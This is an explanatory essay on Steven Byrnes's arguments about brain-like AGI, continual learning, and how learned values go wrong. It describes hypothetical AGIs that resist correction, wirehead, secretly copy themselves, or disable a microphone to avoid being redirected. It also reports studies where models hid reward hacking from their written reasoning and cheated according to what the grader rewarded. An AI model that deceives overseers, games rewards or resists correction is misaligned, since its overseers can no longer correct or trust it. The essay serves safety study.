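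The reply rebuts the claim that this search did most of the design. It is weaker as a forecast, because the number of bits measures how many options a search had and is a poor guide to how much the choice mattered. Byrnes acknowledged that AGI might be only a few such searches away, though he doubted it.

He had also remarked that if any project was searching more radically for learning algorithms, it hadn't produced state-of-the-art results. That is no longer true. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* a machine-discovered reinforcement learning rule that beat the best human-designed rules on Atari games. It also did well on games not used in the search. The rule is a neural network that determines how an agent updates its behaviour and predictions, and the search, rather than the researchers, determined what some of those predictions were about. This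 is much closer to Byrnes's second ingredient than a 104-bit formula is. Even so, people designed the agents, the form of the rule and the method for finding it, and the result learns to play video games, which is far short of learning whatever a person can.

### Five ways to come to understand the world

The most detailed part of the post asks how an AGI would build up its knowledge. Byrnes has in mind an ever-growing web of concepts, which the system can extend to a subject that nobody has thought about before. He distinguishes five cases:

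| Case | Where the understanding comes from | Byrnes's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The inner and outer algorithms build it together, and learning never stops | Very plausible, but not the evolution analogy |
| 2 | The inner algorithm builds it from nothing, and starts again after every change to its design | How the human brain evolved; too slow for engineers |
| 3 | As in Case 2, but knowledge carries over from one version to the next | People must design the format in which it is stored |
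| 4 | People write the starting knowledge, and the inner algorithm extends it | The same |
| 5 | The search produces the starting knowledge and the ability to extend it | The analogy's best chance, but unlikely |

Case 2 fails because it would take too long. A human needs years to acquire common sense, so Byrnes guessed that each attempt at training an early AGI would take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. A company's engineers would look at what went wrong and fix it rather than wait decades while a search made one blind adjustment after each attempt. At that pace, an automated search could collect perhaps dozens of bits of information, enough to tune a few settings, whereas the search that trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, drew on many gigabytes. A company could run many learners at once, as evolution does, but each would need the hardware of a nearly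 working AGI.

According to Byrnes, engineers in Case 3 can carry knowledge over from one version to the next only if they have designed a separate store for it, which means they do much of the design themselves. A reader objected that a search could copy pieces of a trained brain into the next version. Byrnes thought the search would often fail to distinguish the knowledge from the learning algorithm, and would end up editing the wrong one.

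Byrnes placed humans in Case 2 because he thinks they learn almost everything they know within their lifetimes. The human genome holds less than 1 GB, and only part of that could encode knowledge, while the neocortex has over 100 trillion synapses, or more than 12,000 for every bit of genome. After a reader named Aysja pointed out a flaw, Byrnes added a correction saying that the number of synapses isn't the amount of stored information, since 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing.

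Byrnes believes the conclusion holds even under very conservative assumptions, and a rough calculation supports this. If only one synapse in a thousand held a single independent bit, the neocortex would still store about 12 GB. But the comparison limits only the amount of inborn knowledge. It doesn't rule out a few well-chosen megabytes, which could matter a great deal to how a child learns.

### The weakest link

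Byrnes said Case 5 was probably the weakest point in this part of his argument. GPT-3 was already partway to AGI in this sense, since training had given it broad knowledge and some ability to work things out from its prompt. He had two reasons to doubt that a search would get all the way to AGI.

One problem is a conflict in training. If the task is to read a biology textbook and pass a quiz, a model can succeed either by learning from the book or by already knowing biology, and the more it knows at the start, the less it gains from learning. This conflict did not arise in evolution because the genome is too small to store the textbook's contents, but a Case 5 system, by definition, starts out with a vast amount of knowledge.

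GPT-3 suggests that the conflict is milder than this. A new document contains names, facts and arguments that the model can't have stored, so it predicts the next word better if it learns them as it reads. Training can therefore reward both knowledge and quick learning, though it may still not produce a system that can master a whole new field.

The other reason is that the engineers' training algorithm would have to build an open-ended understanding of the world, and then the trained model would have to do so again, by a different method that nobody understood. Byrnes expected that once engineers had such a training algorithm, they would just keep it running. He didn't think later versions of GPT would lead to AGI, but if they did, he expected it to happen through Case 1.

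### Does an AGI have to keep changing its weights?

Case 1 is online learning, in which the system keeps learning while in use. Byrnes meant that it learns even while working on a single question, as well as improving over time. If someone asks the AGI a question and it thinks for ten minutes, what it learns in the first five changes how it thinks in the next five. Similarly, when a person notices that two beliefs conflict and finds a subtler view that reconciles them, they build on that view from then on, whether they are at school or on the job.

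Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, replied that GPT-3 already did this, since it processed the examples in its prompt and that processing was crucial to its answer. Byrnes responded by distinguishing changes to a network's weights from changes to its activations. Training changes the weights, the lasting connection strengths that correspond roughly to synapses. A model in use changes only its activations, the temporary numbers that pass through the network, which are more like working memory. Working memory is enough for someone who has never seen a banana hat to understand one at once, by combining what they know about bananas and hats. But Byrnes thought nobody could learn linear algebra this way, because too many of its ideas depend on other new ideas.

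Shah then asked why an AI couldn't store what it learned in an external memory and leave its weights unchanged. Byrnes gave the example of a new bicycle mechanic, who learns thousands of connected facts, such as how a loose chain looks and what it feels like to the rider, and recalls each one when it's relevant. An external memory has plenty of room, he argued, but the more it holds, the harder it is to find the right fact in time. Another reader found it odd that a system might learn English in its weights and French in its external memory. Shah thought such a split was plausible, with general reasoning in the weights and most facts in memory.

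The two agreed that their disagreement was about whether an effective AGI could work without changing its own weights after training. Shah thought it could, and he expected developers to retrain their systems periodically, with days or more between updates. Even if constant weight changes were more efficient, he would be surprised by a difference of many orders of magnitude.

So far, commercial practice looks more like Shah's picture. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes modern language models as incapable of continual learning, and explains why much as Byrnes did in 2021. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and separately, and the neocortex absorbs them gradually, but language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus. Some research systems, such as Titans, update their weights as they process input. A commenter on *Are we in a continual learning overhang*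 suggested a cheaper method, fine-tuning a model on selected parts of its own experience. New skills may then interfere with old ones, though engineers could perhaps keep the changes in a removable add-on.

Frozen weights have held models back less than Byrnes's argument would suggest. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, using long contexts and written notes to keep track of their work. The argument over notes continues. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* concerns whether a model with fixed weights could imitate what another learner becomes after millions of weight updates. One reply is that a model can do some of its learning outside the network, for example by leaving itself a note about where to look the next time it meets a similar bug.

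Byrnes has since restated his position but kept its core. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, from January 2025, he described open-ended learning as generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them indefinitely. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics. He wrote that the public models of the time could accumulate ideas only within a context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, or when their developers retrained them. He considered a context window far more limited than changes to the weights, but didn't rule out that language models would overcome this within a year.

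Byrnes also noted that AI hadn't yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. By late 2026 it had proved several, but mathematics is a favourable case because software can check a formal proof with certainty. His claim was mainly about fields like law and military strategy, where a learner has to judge for itself whether an idea makes sense.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, he predicted that the most dangerous AI would come from a new and fairly simple learning algorithm rather than from language models. He expected that it would take little further research to get from an unimpressive version to a superintelligent one. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces a revision of his series, he still says that today's language models are not AGI, citing large gaps in long-range planning and execution. If he is wrong about that, the evolution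 analogy describes AGI development fairly well after all, because an automated search found most of what happens inside a language model, and the model then works after the search has stopped.

### The price of a black box

The remaining argument is about speed. When two trained networks of the same design run on computers, one predicting English words and the other predicting the pixels of an image, the processors carry out almost exactly the same operations in the same order, mostly matrix multiplications. Only the numbers differ. The operations look completely different for a fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and quicksort, which puts a list in order, because a programmer wrote separate code for each and a compiler translated it into steps that suit the chip.

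Someone could make the second pair behave like the first by having both computers simulate the same simple general-purpose machine, step by step, but both tasks would probably run many orders of magnitude more slowly. Byrnes thinks a black box is slowed in a similar way. If the inner algorithm has to sort a list and nobody knows that it does, the search has to build a sorting routine out of matrix multiplications. A team that designed the same algorithm by hand would use the chip's own fast operations.

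One commenter put the penalty at well under tenfold for nearly any algorithm that people care about. Engineers can choose a network design that suits the best available hardware, and the search will then learn to use the operations that run efficiently on it. The commenter proposed testing this by finding the best single circuit that can do both the Fourier transform and quicksort, and measuring how much slower it is than a specialised one. For any two algorithms the penalty is at most twofold, because a designer could put both circuits side by side, so a real test needs at least three.

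Byrnes replied that an LSTM, an older type of network, would be hopeless at exploring a tree of moves or at storing past games and replaying them. He granted that a better network might do well, but said that people would have to invent it, which was his point. His reply supports human design of the network but leaves open the size of the penalty, which neither side had measured. The penalty has also become easier to avoid, because a language model can now sort a list by writing and running a few lines of ordinary code. This doesn't help with processes that have to happen inside the network, which Byrnes would say include much of learning.

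The same commenter took the weak progress of automated search as a reason to expect AGI to take longer. Finding an AGI entirely by search might take 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸, which is 100,000 times as many but not impossible.

### Evolution as a warning about goals

The commenter who objected to calling the rats a success was using evolution differently, as a warning that a trained system can end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded. Shah thought evolution illustrated well how inner alignment can fail but was a poor model of how people will build AGI. Byrnes confirmed that his post was only about the analogy to building AGI.

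The warning is central to the idea of a "sharp left turn", a term from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour won't, much as humans began to reason abstractly but didn't start reasoning about how to spread their genes.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejected the parallel. For most of the history of life, what each animal learned was lost when it died, and only genetic changes reached the next generation. Human culture let people pass on what they had learned, which made progress enormously faster. AI training doesn't discard billions of lifetimes of learning in this way, so Pope expects no comparable jump. He has also pointed out that no early human had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection could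 not favour people who cared about it.

A critic in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution has no goals for humans to betray. Defenders of the analogy can accept this, because the analogy requires only that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another. Pope's point about concepts is harder for them to answer, but it also applies to some AIs. A steered optimizer also starts learning without any concept of its designers' intentions, and it may have acquired other goals by the time it forms one.

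In his 2025 review, Byrnes tells a story in which an intelligent designer called Ev takes the place of evolution. She gives early humans their innate drives, leaves for 100,000 years and returns to find ice cream and video games. Ev stands for the programmers, and human learning stands for the AI's training. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* interprets the danger in the story as the length of time a learner goes without close supervision. Pope's objection about discarded lifetimes has less force here, because the humans in the story keep learning and passing on what they know while nobody corrects their drives. Byrnes attributed much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI, and was mostly pessimistic.

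## How an AGI of this design could come to have the wrong goals

Hawkins agrees with Byrnes that people may soon build an AGI on the cortex's principles, but he sees no danger of it wiping people out by accident. *A Thousand Brains* gives three reasons. The neocortex only makes a map of the world, and a map has no goals. Engineers will add safety features, as carmakers did with automatic braking. Finally, a runaway machine would have to accept one request, ignore all later ones, and control enough of the world's communications, production and transport that nobody could stop it.

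Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that a world-model has no goals by itself. But Hawkins also imagines robots building a colony on Mars, and someone would have to give those robots motivation. In his sketch, the neocortex suggests a route across a field where tigers live, and the old brain, which associates tigers with danger, rejects it. Byrnes calls the part that approves or rejects plans the Judge, and asks what code an engineer should put in it. A Judge intelligent enough to understand a Mars colony would need a motivation of its own, while a simple Judge can't understand what the robot is planning.

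Safety features have the same problem. Suppose engineers add a module that stops a robot from copying its own source code. A robot that wanted to copy itself would look for a way around the module, and would be far more intelligent than it. Byrnes would still install one, mainly for the early stages of training, but he expects it to keep working later only if the robot wants it to.

A reader of the review suggested that the Judge could be a neural network that recognises good and bad behaviour and needs no motivation. Byrnes was open to this but didn't know how to train it. He wondered whether engineers would collect 5,000 examples of an AI accepting correction and 5,000 of an AI refusing it.

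### The assumed design

Three weeks after the review, *My AGI Threat Model* put the same idea in terms of reinforcement learning. The AGI has three parts that learn: a world-model, a value function and a planner, which proposes actions and trains of thought. People write a fourth part, which calculates the reward. The learned parts start from random settings and keep learning while the system is in use. Byrnes found this design likely because it extends existing programs such as MuZero and because he thinks the brain works roughly this way. He described the post as a collection of old and new safety ideas he liked, applied to the kind of AGI he found most plausible.

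In standard reinforcement learning, a correct value function satisfies this equation:

*V*(*s*) = E[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′)]

Here *s* is the present situation, *r* is the reward it brings and *s*′ is the next situation. E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ, here a little below 1, again discounts later rewards.

Byrnes's review of Hawkins has an example of why an agent needs such a function. To build the Mars colony, the robot needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant. Suppose that the colony is worth 1, that γ is 0.9, and that each step reliably leads to the next but brings no reward of its own:

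| Situation | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The colony exists | – | 1 |
| The robot has an oxygen machine | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| It has the gear | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| It has the lubricant | 0.9 × 0.81 | 0.73 |

The numbers are only illustrative. Value spreads backwards one link at a time. Once the robot notices that an oxygen machine would help with the colony, it values the machine, and it can then value the gear because of the machine. The robot can search for a lubricant without keeping the whole chain in mind, even though nobody wrote anything about lubricants into the reward calculation.

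Byrnes thinks that any AGI able to break a problem into parts will need some way of coming to want things as means to its goals. But this also leads the agent to value many things that nobody chose. He adds that the brain seems to have no built-in distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means.

### Five ways for learned values to go wrong

Byrnes lists five overlapping causes of inner misalignment. One is that rewards are ambiguous. If an AGI loses reward whenever people catch it lying, it may come to dislike lying or only to dislike getting caught, and both fit its history of rewards equally well. Wanting the reward signal itself always fits that history too. An AGI that wants this might take control of whatever produces the signal, which researchers call wireheading.

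The learning algorithm also has to infer what caused each reward, and it can infer the wrong cause. For example, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett was coming down with the flu when she felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, and she thought she had found true love.

Desires can also conflict. Byrnes likes candy, and he likes the idea of staying healthy. When he isn't hungry, he can settle the conflict in favor of health by throwing out all the candy. Engineers might likewise intend an AGI to balance several motives but end up with an AGI that acts on only one, without being able to predict which.

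The meaning of a goal can change as the agent learns. Suppose the goal is to do what the programmer wants, and the AGI at first thinks of the programmer as a person with one consistent set of wishes. Later it learns that people's wishes contradict each other and depend on context, and it's no longer clear what the goal refers to. Byrnes imagines such a change in an AGI that has been helpful for seven years. It reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything is conscious, and stops valuing human lives above those of ants.

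Finally, an agent that understands its own training has a reason to stop that training from changing its current goals. People do this when they leave their phone on the other side of the room so that they won't check Facebook. Hawkins's book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. Byrnes found it remarkable that Hawkins could recommend this and still see no risk in giving machines a similar motivation system.

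Most of these examples come from human life. If the brain is roughly the assumed kind of learner, they show that such a learner can have these faults, but not how often an engineered system would have them or how serious they would be.

### What a value function should match

Byrnes originally wrote that the value function would certainly differ from the reward function, because the two take different inputs. The reward might depend only on whether someone is pressing a button, whereas the value function assigns value to concepts in the world-model. For example, a person can dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, even though no innate circuit evaluates that idea.

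The alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that nobody wants the two functions to be equal, because the value function should solve the equation above and the solution normally differs from the reward. His example was an agent rewarded for being high up. At the top of a slide, its reward is still high, but the value of being there is low because it will soon be at the bottom. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each moment at the top gives a reward of 1, each moment on the ground gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Being about to slide down for good is then worth 1, while staying on a safe platform of the same height is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10.

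Byrnes replied "you're right, I was wrong" and changed the post to compare the value function with the sum of rewards. The post still describes the two as necessarily misaligned, which is too strong, because a function of learned concepts can in principle predict future reward correctly. The five causes still support the weaker claim that learning may not find the right solution, especially for situations unlike any the agent has met, and this claim doesn't depend on the point about inputs. Demski proposed a suitable standard for judging a value function. Its predictions should almost never be catastrophically wrong, and being good on average isn't enough.

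Demski also preferred an agent that could consult the reward function directly, because one that has to learn what brings reward may learn to want the reward signal itself. Byrnes answered that in his design the value function already serves as the agent's goals, and rewards only edit it occasionally. He said such an agent could come to want the signal but doesn't have to, just as some people are hedonists and others aren't. Demski found this reasonable but still saw no easy way to give the agent evidence that would rule out wireheading.

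By 2025 Byrnes had stated the problem more precisely. An agent uses its value function to choose between plans, and the reward corrects that function only after the agent has carried out a plan. The correction comes too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself onto other computers or to rewrite the reward function.

Another critic has pointed out that most of the system's ability comes from the planner, so the planner might develop goals of its own and learn to propose plans that fool the value function. In that case, even a correct value function wouldn't make the system safe.

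### When the reward itself is wrong

Byrnes argues that outer misalignment can arise because people have to write the reward function in code, directly or indirectly. Code can't refer to a common-sense idea like honesty, so they have to approximate it, and a capable agent will find the cases where the approximation fails.

In the review, Byrnes imagines an AGI running a company whose shareholders threaten to sue unless its only goal is a higher share price. For a year or two it makes good business decisions while working out how to hack the stock exchange and set the price to infinity. To stop anyone from undoing this, it secretly copies itself around the internet and hires freelancers who unknowingly help it make a pandemic virus. Byrnes expects readers to say that share price was obviously a bad goal, and asks them which goal they would use instead and how they would write the code.

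Human feedback could keep correcting the reward, but it's expensive, and people can't always tell whether an AGI did the right thing, let alone whether it did so for the right reason.

The other cause is rewards that engineers add to make a system more capable. An AGI may need a reward for curiosity to learn much. But it might then end up with the goal of inventing ever harder mathematical problems, and use up all the resources it can get to keep doing so.

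Byrnes doubted that solving the inner and outer problems separately would help much. He had more hope for methods that connect people's intentions directly to the agent's values, such as finding human values inside its world-model or making it corrigible (willing to let people correct it and switch it off).

### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

Hawkins thought that a machine would ignore later requests only if someone designed it to. Byrnes answered with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot wants only to fetch coffee, and it sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. It predicts that once it hears the new request it will stop wanting coffee, so the coffee will never arrive. That is a bad outcome by its present values, so it switches off its microphone. Researchers call the general pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can give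 an agent the same reasons to stay switched on, keep its goals and acquire resources.

A sensible programmer would choose a better goal than coffee, but Byrnes thinks a small error could still cause the same problem. He wants to solve climate change, so an AGI whose only goal was to do what he wanted would work on climate change as a means to that goal. If it also came to value a stable climate for its own sake, as the robot might come to value lubricant, it would have a reason to carry on when he told it to stop.

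He then sets out six assumptions that together would probably lead to catastrophe even if AI improved gradually. The last column is an assessment of how much the argument depends on each one.

| Assumption | Byrnes's main reason | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AGIs will at least sometimes have goals that make them resist correction, and engineers won't know how to fix this | The causes described above | High |
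| More and more groups will be able to build them | People publish their methods, and there are suitable chips all over the world | Medium |
| Nobody will have a convincing argument that safe goals are impossible | Wanting to help people looks like a possible state of a value function | Low |
| There will be no easy, safe way to test a proposed solution | The AGI will keep learning after the test and meet new opportunities | High |
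| No safer design will be available in time | People will know one way to build AGI before they know several | Medium |
| Misaligned AGIs could do irreversible harm even if others are aligned | They can steal, lie and start wars, and may have a head start | High |

If engineers could test an AGI safely, they could find bad goals and keep trying until they fixed them. Humanity could also survive some early failures if aligned AGIs could contain the misaligned ones. Byrnes called most of the assumptions likely without giving probabilities, and he was least sure about the contest between AGIs. One commenter was about 80% confident that things would go fairly well if at least one group of powerful AIs shared human values, because the groups would negotiate rather than fight. Byrnes doubted that AGIs of this kind could easily merge their goals or verify each other's promises, but said he had no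 confidence in either direction.

The same commenter questioned whether the series of worsening accidents that Byrnes expected would happen, arguing that weak systems couldn't do much damage and strong ones would wait until they could win. The commenter worried more about an AGI that stayed where it was and charmed the institution that built it into relying on its advice.

Byrnes concluded that safety research was urgent even if AGI was a century away. He argued that it gets harder over time to persuade everyone to take a different technical route, and that some work, like developing basic concepts or building a scientific consensus, can't be rushed. He wanted some researchers to concentrate on this design and on how reward changes the brain's value function.

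Rohin Shah disagreed with some details but thought this was a good threat model to work on. He liked that it described a fairly concrete kind of AGI, with a plausible account of how people might build it and how it could then cause harm. He also thought the scenario's plausibility deserved further study, because it would affect which research people should do. Byrnes's argument can't settle how plausible the scenario is, because it works out what might follow from a design that nobody has yet scaled up to AGI, and it depends on future engineers having no better way to choose rewards.

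### "The Era of Experience"

In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents will become superhuman mainly by learning from their own experience. Byrnes had assumed a very similar future. In his April 2025 post *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he agreed with their forecast but not with their plan for controlling the agents.

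Silver and Sutton suggested building rewards from a mixture of measurements of the world and letting the user's feedback adjust the mixture. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Byrnes answered that an agent could get more reward by forcing the user to exercise on pain of death, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent whose reward was the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adjusting the mixture wouldn't help if every available mixture was dangerous, and an agent rewarded for good feedback could force people to give it.

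These examples assume an agent with great power and no other motives. Byrnes says weaker agents will work well for years, because engineers can watch for bad behaviour, switch the agent off, change the reward and try again. He expects this method to fail once an agent can anticipate it and hide its plans.

Limiting the agent to short-term rewards might remove the incentive to seize power, but Byrnes thinks it would also remove the long-term planning that makes such agents useful. He still believes a safe reward function probably exists, because human brains seem to have one that makes most people care about others.

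### Evidence from language models

Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning too, and some of the problems on Byrnes's list have appeared. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates, from a small training run, the effect of putting direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with reward hacking (earning reward by cheating) became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats missing from the model's written reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the true number of cheats, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without this pressure, the share of unmentioned cheats stayed about the same.

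This resembles Byrnes's example of an AI that learns only to avoid getting caught lying. But training could have removed the words without changing the behaviour they described, so this doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what a model had learned to pursue. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each further on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that required breaking a promise to a supervisor.

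| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the model's apparent honesty late in training depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The trend also appeared on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied. As Højmark and colleagues explain, a model whose goal is to please its grader behaves identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right things. Byrnes described this ambiguity in 2021, and the experiment measured it in a real system. The figures are for a version of o3 without safety training, unlike the one OpenAI released.

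The language models in these experiments also differ from the AGI Byrnes had in mind. They pick up human habits, including kindness, by first learning to imitate human text, without any reward, whereas his AGI would have to acquire every motive through its rewards. Language models also generally don't use a separate value function to choose plans, and their weights stay fixed while people use them. The experiments therefore support his warnings about ambiguous and badly chosen rewards, but they provide little evidence about goals that change as an agent keeps learning.

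Byrnes accepts that a language model's good behaviour is some evidence of good motives. In *Foom & Doom 2*, from June 2025, he predicted that failures of this kind would return in a more serious form with the next type of AI, because people would write its rewards in code instead of natural language. That distinction is not entirely clear-cut, because the code can call a trained model that judges behaviour against written instructions. Byrnes replies that this changes how an agent can exploit its reward but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

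Byrnes was fairly relaxed about the language models of the time. In an April 2025 comment, he called o3's dishonesty a minor problem that companies would correct very soon without any new ideas. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This supports his prediction, though the improvement took longer than he suggested. But a model that has learned to avoid whatever its grader punishes would also cheat less, and some models already recognise tests for reward-seeking and give the answer they think the tester wants.
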